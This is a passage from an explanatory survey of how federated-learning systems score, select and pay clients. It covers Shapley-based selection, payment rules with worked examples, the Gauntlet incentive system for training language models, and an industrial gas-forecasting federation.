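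Another drawback of paying by Everybody-Else is that the differences between clients' scores shrink quickly as the federation grows, because with honest reports the score before rescaling equals a constant plus αᵢ / (N − 1)². Suppose nine clients reach a utility of 80 and their α values add up to 80. A client with an α of zero scores 8.75, while one that contributes three times the average scores 9.17. Paying by this score is therefore close to equal pay, even for a free rider. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept paying null players because real free riders can disguise themselves with random updates, but a free rider that sends harmless noise would be paid just as much under this rule.

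### How accurate the two scores are

The tests used the nine-client image federations from the section on testing scores. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared single-round scores with exact Shapley values from retraining.

| Score | Who computes it | Can a client raise its own share? | Spearman correlation with exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal loss | The client itself | Yes, by misreporting | 0.48 to 0.75 |
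| Fair-Private | The client itself | Yes, by misreporting | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Everybody-Else | The other clients | Yes, by lowering the others' scores | 0.84 to 0.97 |

Fair-Private and Everybody-Else rank clients about equally well, as the formulas imply. Their correlations with Shapley values from reconstruction stayed high as the federation grew, though on CIFAR-10 Fair-Private's correlation fell from 0.95 with six clients to 0.87 with 15. Accuracy was lower when clients had similar data.

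Both scores assume that every client takes part in each round and that clients don't collude or use false identities. Sending out the test set is also a risk, because the self-promotion attack by Pejo and colleagues needed it. Their attacker also used the honest clients' updates, but secure aggregation hides those.

### Scores from changing groups

When different clients take part in each round, the server can learn something about individual clients from the sums of their updates alone. *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2020) scores clients by relating changes in the shared model to which randomly selected clients took part. In tests with one cheater among five clients, the cheater's score was 23 to 27 points below the honest clients' average. With 100 clients, the gap was 1.4 to 5 points. The method found cheaters more often than random guessing did, but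 it is not designed to catch carefully disguised attacks.

FedGT, another method that Jaramillo Velez and colleagues describe, shows the server the summed updates of chosen groups of clients. The server can test more coalitions this way, but each client has less privacy because its update is combined with fewer others. Neither method suits a small federation where every client takes part in every round and expects full protection.

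Hiding the scores can help dishonest clients too. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) compares two ways of paying clients. One publishes quality scores and pays in proportion to them. The other keeps the scores private, uses a zero-knowledge proof to show only that a client met a minimum quality, and pays every client that passed according to the deposit, or stake, it put down. Suppose ten honest clients each have a quality of 0.9, and one attacker enters under five names, each with a quality of 0.5, just enough to pass. With equal stakes, the attacker receives 22 percent of the reward when scores are public and 33 percent when they are private. The paper proves that private scores give the attacker more whenever the honest clients' average quality is higher than the false clients' average.

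## Using the scores to choose and pay clients

A score that works well for choosing clients can work badly for paying them, because selection requires predicting what a client will contribute, while payment requires measuring what it has already contributed.

### Choosing clients by Shapley value

FedAvg picks each round's clients at random. Nagalapatti and Narayanam (2021), in *Game of Gradients*, replaced the random draw with one that favours clients with high Shapley values. Their method, S-FedAvg, keeps a relevance score φ for every client:

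1. Every client starts with the same relevance, 1/K for K clients.
2. The server turns the relevance scores into selection chances with the softmax function, chanceₖ = exp(φₖ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ), and draws the round's clients.
3. The selected clients train and send their updates. The server averages subsets of these updates, tests the resulting models on a validation set, and estimates Shapley values from ten random joining orders.
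4. For each selected client, the server sets φ to 0.75 times its old value plus 0.25 times the new Shapley value. The other clients keep their scores.

Nagalapatti and Narayanam tested this with ten clients and a model that classifies even digits. Six clients held images of even digits, and the other four held odd digits labelled as even ones, such as 1s labelled as 0s. The server drew five clients in each of 100 rounds. The model's accuracy was unstable from round to round under FedAvg but rose smoothly under S-FedAvg. With S-FedAvg, the relevance of the four clients with mislabelled data stayed below that of the other six.

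The softmax step makes S-FedAvg sensitive to the unit of accuracy, so anyone implementing it has to choose the scale deliberately. If A, B and C earned the same Shapley values in every round, their relevance would settle at those values. With accuracy as a fraction, the values are 0.353, 0.263 and 0.183, and the chances of a single draw are 36, 33 and 31 percent, which is close to uniform random selection. With accuracy in percentage points, the values are 35.3, 26.3 and 18.3, and the server would draw A 99.99 percent of the time.

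An outside comparison was less favourable to S-FedAvg. *Greedy Shapley Client Selection for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (Singhal, Pandey and Popovski, 2023) compared it with random selection and the paper's own method, GreedyFed. The experiments used 300 clients with three selected per round on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and 200 clients with 20 selected per round on CIFAR-10. The table gives final test accuracy in percent.

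| Test | Random selection (FedAvg) | S-FedAvg | GreedyFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, very uneven classes | 92.2 | 91.9 | 94.1 |
| FashionMNIST, very uneven classes | 82.8 | 81.0 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven classes | 41.0 | 40.7 | 50.3 |
| MNIST, nearly even classes | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.0 |
| FashionMNIST, nearly even classes | 85.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-10, nearly even classes | 51.7 | 51.9 | 50.8 |
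| MNIST, very uneven classes, noisy updates | 63.6 | 62.8 | 87.3 |

S-FedAvg did no better than random selection, although Singhal and colleagues write that all the Shapley-based methods beat the other baselines. This is probably because small Shapley values give every client nearly the same chance of being selected. The server also had little evidence about each client on MNIST, where 400 rounds with three clients each give every client four rounds on average.

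GreedyFed first measures each client once, then always selects the clients with the highest average Shapley value, which it estimates with GTG-Shapley. It averages only over the rounds in which a client took part, so missing a round doesn't lower a client's average. GreedyFed helped most in the test in the last row of the table, where clients added noise of different strengths to their updates for privacy and GreedyFed learned to avoid the noisiest clients. When clients had similar data, random selection was slightly better.

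Shapley values from early rounds, when the model improves fastest, tend to be larger than those from later rounds. *Federated Learning within Global Energy Budget over Heterogeneous Edge Accelerators* (2025) therefore rescales the values within each round before using them to select clients.

### Clients that the server stops measuring

A client that the server no longer selects sends no updates, so its score can't recover. Suppose C's first update lowers accuracy because it pulls a barely trained model towards a rare class. Under GreedyFed, C then has a negative average score. The selected clients' averages shrink as the model improves more slowly, which eventually lets the server select other clients, but those averages shrink towards zero and may never fall below C's, in which case the federation would lose a class because of one bad round. Singhal and colleagues warn that Shapley values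 can be unfair to clients with unique classes, and their tests used validation data that resembled the training data.

Shi and colleagues point out that a client the server never picks earns no rewards and gets a model that may not fit its data, so it has little reason to stay.

One remedy is to guarantee each client a minimum rate of participation. *An Efficiency-boosting Client Selection Scheme for Federated Learning with Fairness Guarantee* (2020) does this by keeping a number for each client, called a queue, that rises while the client is not selected. Suppose every client should take part in at least one round in five. A client's queue then grows by 0.2 in each round it misses and falls by 0.8 in each round it joins. If the server ranks clients by score plus queue, a client whose score is 0.5 too low gets a turn after missing three rounds, provided the other clients' queues are at zero.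 *Emulating Full Participation* (2024) also converts long-term fairness constraints into queues that the server can handle one round at a time.

A queue's design determines which clients it protects. In *Fairness-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning*, the queue grows faster for clients with a higher reputation, so it helps good clients that have been passed over but does little for a client whose score is wrongly low.

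Another remedy is to explore. In each round, FedOwen (KhademSohi and colleagues) has a set probability of picking clients that it has rarely selected or that have scored low. Otherwise it picks the top contributors, with a bonus for clients whose scores are uncertain. It counts any contribution below a small threshold as zero, so a very bad past score hurts a client's chances no more than a score of zero.

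According to Shi and colleagues, two studies of participation guarantees found that fairer selection can raise final accuracy but makes training less efficient. This loss of efficiency is relative to picking the fastest clients. Compared with random selection, the queue-based scheme from 2020 trained much faster and reached about the same accuracy.

One way Nagalapatti and Narayanam address the cause of a low score is to compute Shapley values on validation images of a single class. In their test, clients that held the digit 2 scored higher for that class than clients without it. A server could keep a score for every class and never drop the highest-scoring client for any class, which would protect client C as long as the validation set contains C's class.

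The second idea is to restore a client's score after it repairs its data. In one test, a client had swapped the labels 2 and 4, and S-FedAvg lowered its relevance. Once the model was stable, the server sent the clients the model's accuracy on each class. The client saw that the model labelled most of its "2" images as 4, and it changed the labels in round 17. The server then raised the client's relevance to the average of all clients to give it a fair chance of selection again.

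In a federation of ten hospitals, all clients can train in every round, so the server can simply keep scoring a client's updates without merging them into the model. The client still has to train, but its score stays current, and the server can readmit it when its updates improve.

### Dividing 1,000 units

The table shows how the scoring rule affects payments. It divides a budget of 1,000 units among A, B and C in proportion to their scores under five rules, rounded to whole units. The last two columns assume that taking part costs each client 200 units and that payment is its only benefit.

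| Rule | A | B | C | Who leaves | Utility of those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported size | 600 | 300 | 100 | C | 64 |
| Standalone accuracy | 462 | 385 | 154 | C | 64 |
| Marginal loss | 357 | 71 | 571 | B | 78 |
| Shapley value | 442 | 329 | 229 | Nobody | 80 |
| Equal pay | 333 | 333 | 333 | Nobody | 80 |

C's pay ranges from 100 to 571 units for the same data, depending on the scoring rule. C leaves if pay is based on reported size or standalone accuracy, and its departure hurts the model most. B leaves if pay is based on marginal loss, but the federation loses only 2 points without it. The Shapley value keeps every client at the current participation cost, but at a cost of 250, C would leave under that rule too.

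At a cost of 200 units, the first three rules violate individual rationality, which the menus of contracts also had to satisfy. Zeng and colleagues list budget balance, which means that payments don't exceed the budget, as another desirable property of a payment scheme. Dividing a fixed sum always meets this condition, but a fixed price per point may not.

A server can also use scores to set prices instead of shares. Shi and colleagues describe a scheme that combines reputations with bids. Suppose three clients with reputations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 ask for 45, 36 and 40 units, or 50, 60 and 80 units per point of reputation. A server that needs two clients chooses the two with the lowest rates and pays both at the third client's rate, so they receive 72 and 48 units. A client with a better reputation can therefore ask for more and still win.

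### Negative scores and noisy ones

Some scores are negative, and the server needs a rule for them before it can divide a budget. For example, three other clients might have Shapley values of 50, 40 and −10.

| Treatment | First client | Second client | Third client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sign | 625 | 500 | −125 |
| Set negative scores to zero | 556 | 444 | 0 |
| Subtract the lowest score from all | 545 | 455 | 0 |

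Keeping negative scores negative means charging the third client, which requires a contract that allows it. Subtracting the lowest score from every score always leaves the lowest-scoring client with nothing, as happened to C in the section on testing scores.

If the server adds up scores over many rounds, it should set negative totals to zero only at the end. For example, a free rider whose updates score +1 or −1 at random in each round has a total close to zero after 100 rounds. If the server sets each negative score to zero before adding, the total is about 50.

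Since scores also vary between training runs, a federation can reduce the effect on pay by dividing half of the budget equally and half by score. With the Shapley values, A, B and C would then receive 388, 331 and 281 units, and an error in a client's share of the score would change its pay by half as much as if the whole budget were divided by score.

### Paying out of later revenue

Often a federation has no budget during training because the money will come from selling the finished model. Shi and colleagues describe a scheme for this case, the Federated Learning Incentivizer, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020. It uses contribution scores to determine how much the federation owes each client. A client's regret is the difference between this amount and what the client has received so far. When revenue arrives, the scheme divides it to raise the clients' collective benefit while keeping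 regret and waiting time as equal as possible across clients. Clients that contributed more good data or have waited longer receive more of each payment.

Waiting time matters when clients join at different times. Suppose the federation owes A 442 units from the last quarter, owes C 229 units that are four quarters old, and has 200 units to pay out. Splitting the 200 in proportion to the debts would give A 132 and C 68. A simple rule with the same aim as the Incentivizer would multiply each debt by the number of quarters it has been outstanding. The weights would be 442 and 916, so A would receive 65 and C 135.

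Payment from revenue can't exceed the budget, but it moves the risk to the clients. If the model doesn't sell, they have paid for training and receive nothing. A client with high running costs may therefore prefer a smaller payment in advance.

### Paying with better or worse models

A federation can reward clients with the model instead of money, giving better versions to those with higher scores. Shi and colleagues recommend this when clients compete, because a strong contributor may object if a rival with poor data gets the same model.

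The scoring rule matters even more when the reward is a model rather than money. Suppose the highest scorer receives the full model, worth 80 points, and every other client receives a model with utility proportional to that client's score.

| Rule | A's model | B's model | C's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client trains alone | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Reported size | 80 | 40 | 13 |
| Standalone accuracy | 80 | 67 | 27 |
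| Marginal loss | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| Shapley value | 80 | 60 | 42 |

Scoring by reported size would give B and C worse models than they can train alone, and scoring by marginal loss would do the same to A and B. Scoring by standalone accuracy avoids this because every client gets its own result multiplied by the same factor, here 1.33.

The main objection to this kind of reward is that models can be copied freely. If A is paid 100 units more, someone else has to be paid 100 less, but C could have the 80-point model without A or B losing anything. Under the Shapley rule, the federation gives C a model 38 points worse only to preserve the ranking, and if C is a hospital, its patients get worse diagnoses. The argument for withholding the better model is that it gives clients a reason to contribute. This argument is strongest when the clients are commercial rivals.

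Shi and colleagues describe two ways of producing the different models. Hierarchically Fair Federated Learning (HFFL) sorts clients into levels by characteristics such as data quality and size, and trains one model per level. Clients on higher levels train a lower-level model on only as much data as the clients on that level do, while clients on lower levels use all their data to train the higher-level models. If A, B and C were on three levels by size, C's model would use 1,000 records from each client, or 3,000 in total. B's would use 7,000 and A's all 10,000. The clients would process 20,000 records per pass over the data, instead of 10,000 for a single model. Some of the characteristics that determine a client's level are self-reported, so a client can get a better model by lying about them.

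The second scheme, FPPDL, has no server. Clients assess each other in pairs, earn points for what they share, and exchange the points for parts of the other clients' updates. Each client gets its own version of the model. According to Shi and colleagues, these methods still can't build a model with a precise level of performance. A federation that promised C a 42-point model couldn't reliably deliver one. CFFL, which sends each client part of the combined update, has the same problem. Newer schemes, such as those based on information gain, first compute a target quality for each client, but someone still has to train a model that meets it.

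### Gauntlet: paying strangers for updates

Gauntlet is the best-documented system that pays for scored updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) used it to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, as they report in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens. Anyone can register as a client without approval, and clients may be anonymous.

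This isn't quite federated learning, because the clients have no private data. They all train on the same public collection of web text and contribute computing power. But the scoring problem is the same, since the system has to judge updates from clients whose training it can't observe. Validators, participants who deposit tokens that they can lose for dishonest work, take over the server's role of scoring. In each round:

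1. Every client receives its own random portion of the text, trains on it and publishes its update within a short time window. It may use extra data as well.
2. A validator runs cheap checks on many clients. It checks that the update arrived on time and in the right format, and it compares a few of the client's parameters with its own to see whether the client's model has fallen more than about three steps behind.
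3. The validator picks a few clients at random for a full test. It measures the loss of the shared model on random text, applies a small step along the client's update, and measures the loss again. The difference is the client's loss score.
4. It ranks the tested clients by loss score and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.
5. It repeats the loss test on the text assigned to the client. If the update helps more on this text than on random text, the client earns +1, and otherwise −1. A moving average of these results, μ, measures whether the client does its own work. Each failed check in step 2 multiplies μ by 0.75.
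6. The client's overall score is its rating multiplied by μ.

Step 4 ranks the clients because raw loss scores jump from one round to the next even if a client does nothing differently, while the order of the clients within a single round is much more stable. In a simulation with three clients, the rating quickly separated a normal client from one that processed twice as much text and one that had fallen three rounds behind, although their loss scores fluctuated widely.

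Step 5 is meant to catch copying. Clients publish their updates, so a dishonest client could submit another's update as its own. A copied update helps equally on the copier's assigned text and on random text, so the copier's μ and score stay near zero. If a client registers twice and submits the same update under both names, at least one of the names should fail the check.

This defence may have a gap. The owner of two accounts could train a single update on the text assigned to both, and the update would help on both portions. A validator would have to compare the updates directly to catch this, and a little added noise could make that harder. Lidin and colleagues did not report a test of this case.

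To set each client's share of the reward, the validator subtracts the lowest score from every score, squares the results and divides each square by the sum of the squares. Squaring gives the highest-scoring clients a larger share. Clients that score 1, 2 and 3 above the minimum earn 7, 29 and 64 percent of the reward. Without the square, they would earn 17, 33 and 50 percent.

Squaring discourages owners from splitting their hardware among several accounts. Suppose an owner with ten processors can score 10 above the minimum with one account, or 1 above it with each of ten accounts. The single account has a weight of 100, and the ten accounts have a combined weight of 10. But if doubling an account's hardware raises its margin over the minimum by less than about 40 percent, its weight less than doubles, and the owner earns more by splitting the hardware between two accounts.

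The same formula would suit a federation of hospitals badly. It would turn the Shapley values of A, B and C into payments of 819, 181 and 0 units. Gauntlet loses little when its weakest client leaves because its clients are interchangeable, but hospital C isn't interchangeable with the others.

Lidin and colleagues separate pay from influence on the model. They give the 15 highest scorers equal weight in the combined update and the others none. They first rescale each update so that a client can't dominate the result by sending a very large one. They acknowledge that the scores may miss malicious behaviour and that a single harmful update could get through before the client's score drops. Another weakness is that the validator with the largest deposit alone chose the list of top clients and supplied the official copy of the model.

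### What the two language-model runs show

The 1.2-billion-parameter run lasted 20,000 rounds, with five clients fully tested in each. The table compares the resulting model with one that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally on 15 machines for the same number of steps. It gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on three question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
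|---|---|---|---|
| Trained through Gauntlet | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| Trained conventionally | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |

The two models are practically equal. The Gauntlet model's loss fell faster in the first half of training, which suggests that some clients tried to score higher by processing more text than the standard script required. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody could count the tokens (pieces of words) that the clients used. Lidin and colleagues estimate 100 to 200 billion, compared with 120 billion for the conventional run.

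*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) applied Gauntlet to a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Registration was open, but few people could afford to take part because each client needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. At least 70 different clients contributed during the run. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and 80.6 percent on HellaSwag. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6 and 84.3 percent respectively.

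On average, 24.4 clients submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of these updates went into the model, although there was room for 20. Gauntlet therefore rejected nearly a third of the updates, often while places were still free. The designers had tuned the rewards to attract slightly more clients than the run needed, so when one dropped out, another could quickly replace it.

Both runs show that a server can score anonymous clients continuously, pay them, and still obtain a good model. They are much weaker evidence that the scores were right. Neither run had a comparison in which the server picked clients at random or paid them equally, so the good results may owe more to the rescaling of updates or to the clients' honesty than to the scores. The benchmark results also depend on other choices, such as the short final phase on curated text that raised Covenant-72B's MMLU score from 62.5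 to 67.1. Nobody retrained either model without some of the high scorers, or checked whether the rejected updates would have done harm. Since all clients drew on the same pool of text, the runs offer no evidence about clients with rare data.

Clients paid in tokens also risk the token losing value. In *TAO's 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit*, Brooks (2026) reported in November 2026 that Bittensor's token, TAO, had lost 10.9 percent of its value in one day, and attributed the fall mostly to a general retreat from cryptocurrencies. Such a fall can cut the value of a client's pay by about a tenth even if its score hasn't changed. A federation that pays in tokens could fix the amounts in an ordinary currency and convert them on the day of payment.

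### Industrial federations

Few companies have published how they divide rewards, but the ENN Group, a Chinese gas supplier, is an exception. *Hierarchical Federated Learning Incentivization for Gas Usage Estimation* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a federation in which two ENN gas companies in different cities jointly train a model that forecasts gas use. Each company also runs a vertical federation with the heating stations in its area, in which the company holds the weather data and the stations hold their heating plans.

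The HI-GAS scheme divides two separate pots of money among the companies. The first rewards data quality, measured as the correlation between a company's input data (past gas use and weather) and its actual gas use, multiplied by its share of the records. The second rewards contribution to the model. Each company trains a model alone and compares its forecasts with those of the shared model. A company's contribution is the average improvement that all the other companies get from using the shared model.

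| Company | Records | Quality score | Share of quality pot | Contribution score | Share of contribution pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 530 | 0.046 | 5.2% | 0.025 | 18.4% |
| B | 9,404 | 0.844 | 94.8% | 0.111 | 81.6% |

These gas companies are not the A and B of the earlier examples. With only two companies, each one's contribution is the other's gain in accuracy. A's forecasts became 11.1 points more accurate, which is B's contribution, and B's became 2.5 points more accurate, which is A's. If the two pots were the same size, A, which has 5 percent of the records, would receive about 12 percent of the money.

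Sun and colleagues say A got a larger share of the second pot because its data is of high quality, but their figures don't support this. Dividing each quality score by the company's share of the records gives a correlation of 0.86 for A and 0.89 for B. A more likely explanation is that even a few records from another city help, while thousands of similar ones add little.

The contribution formula would work less well in a larger federation, because it credits a client with improvements that others may have caused. Suppose nine honest companies each gain 5 points and a tenth, which has no useful data, gains 40. Each company's score is the average gain of the other nine, so the tenth scores 5 and each honest company scores 80/9, or about 8.9. The tenth would collect 5.9 percent of the pot and each honest company 10.5 percent. A company can also raise its share by overstating how well its own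 model worked before it joined, since this lowers the others' scores.

The scheme seemed to change behaviour. After ENN introduced it, gas company B removed poor records, which cut its data from 11,414 records to 9,404. Its quality score rose from 0.027 to 0.844 and its contribution score rose by 20 percent. Its total reward also rose, although the amounts are confidential. This evidence comes from one company before and after the change, with no comparison group. For the heating stations, Sun and colleagues compared real heating plans with partly random ones. The real plans had quality scores about five times as high, so a station that invents its plans would earn less.

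Less information is available about other industrial federations. Zeng and colleagues name MELLODDY, a drug-discovery consortium, and projects at the Chinese bank WeBank and the reinsurer Swiss Re. They also concluded in 2021 that research on incentives had neglected cross-silo federations like these, and that most schemes were designed for phones and other devices. In ENN's federation, a single group owns the gas companies and can impose a payment rule. Drug companies in a consortium are independent and compete directly, so they have to agree on a rule by contract.
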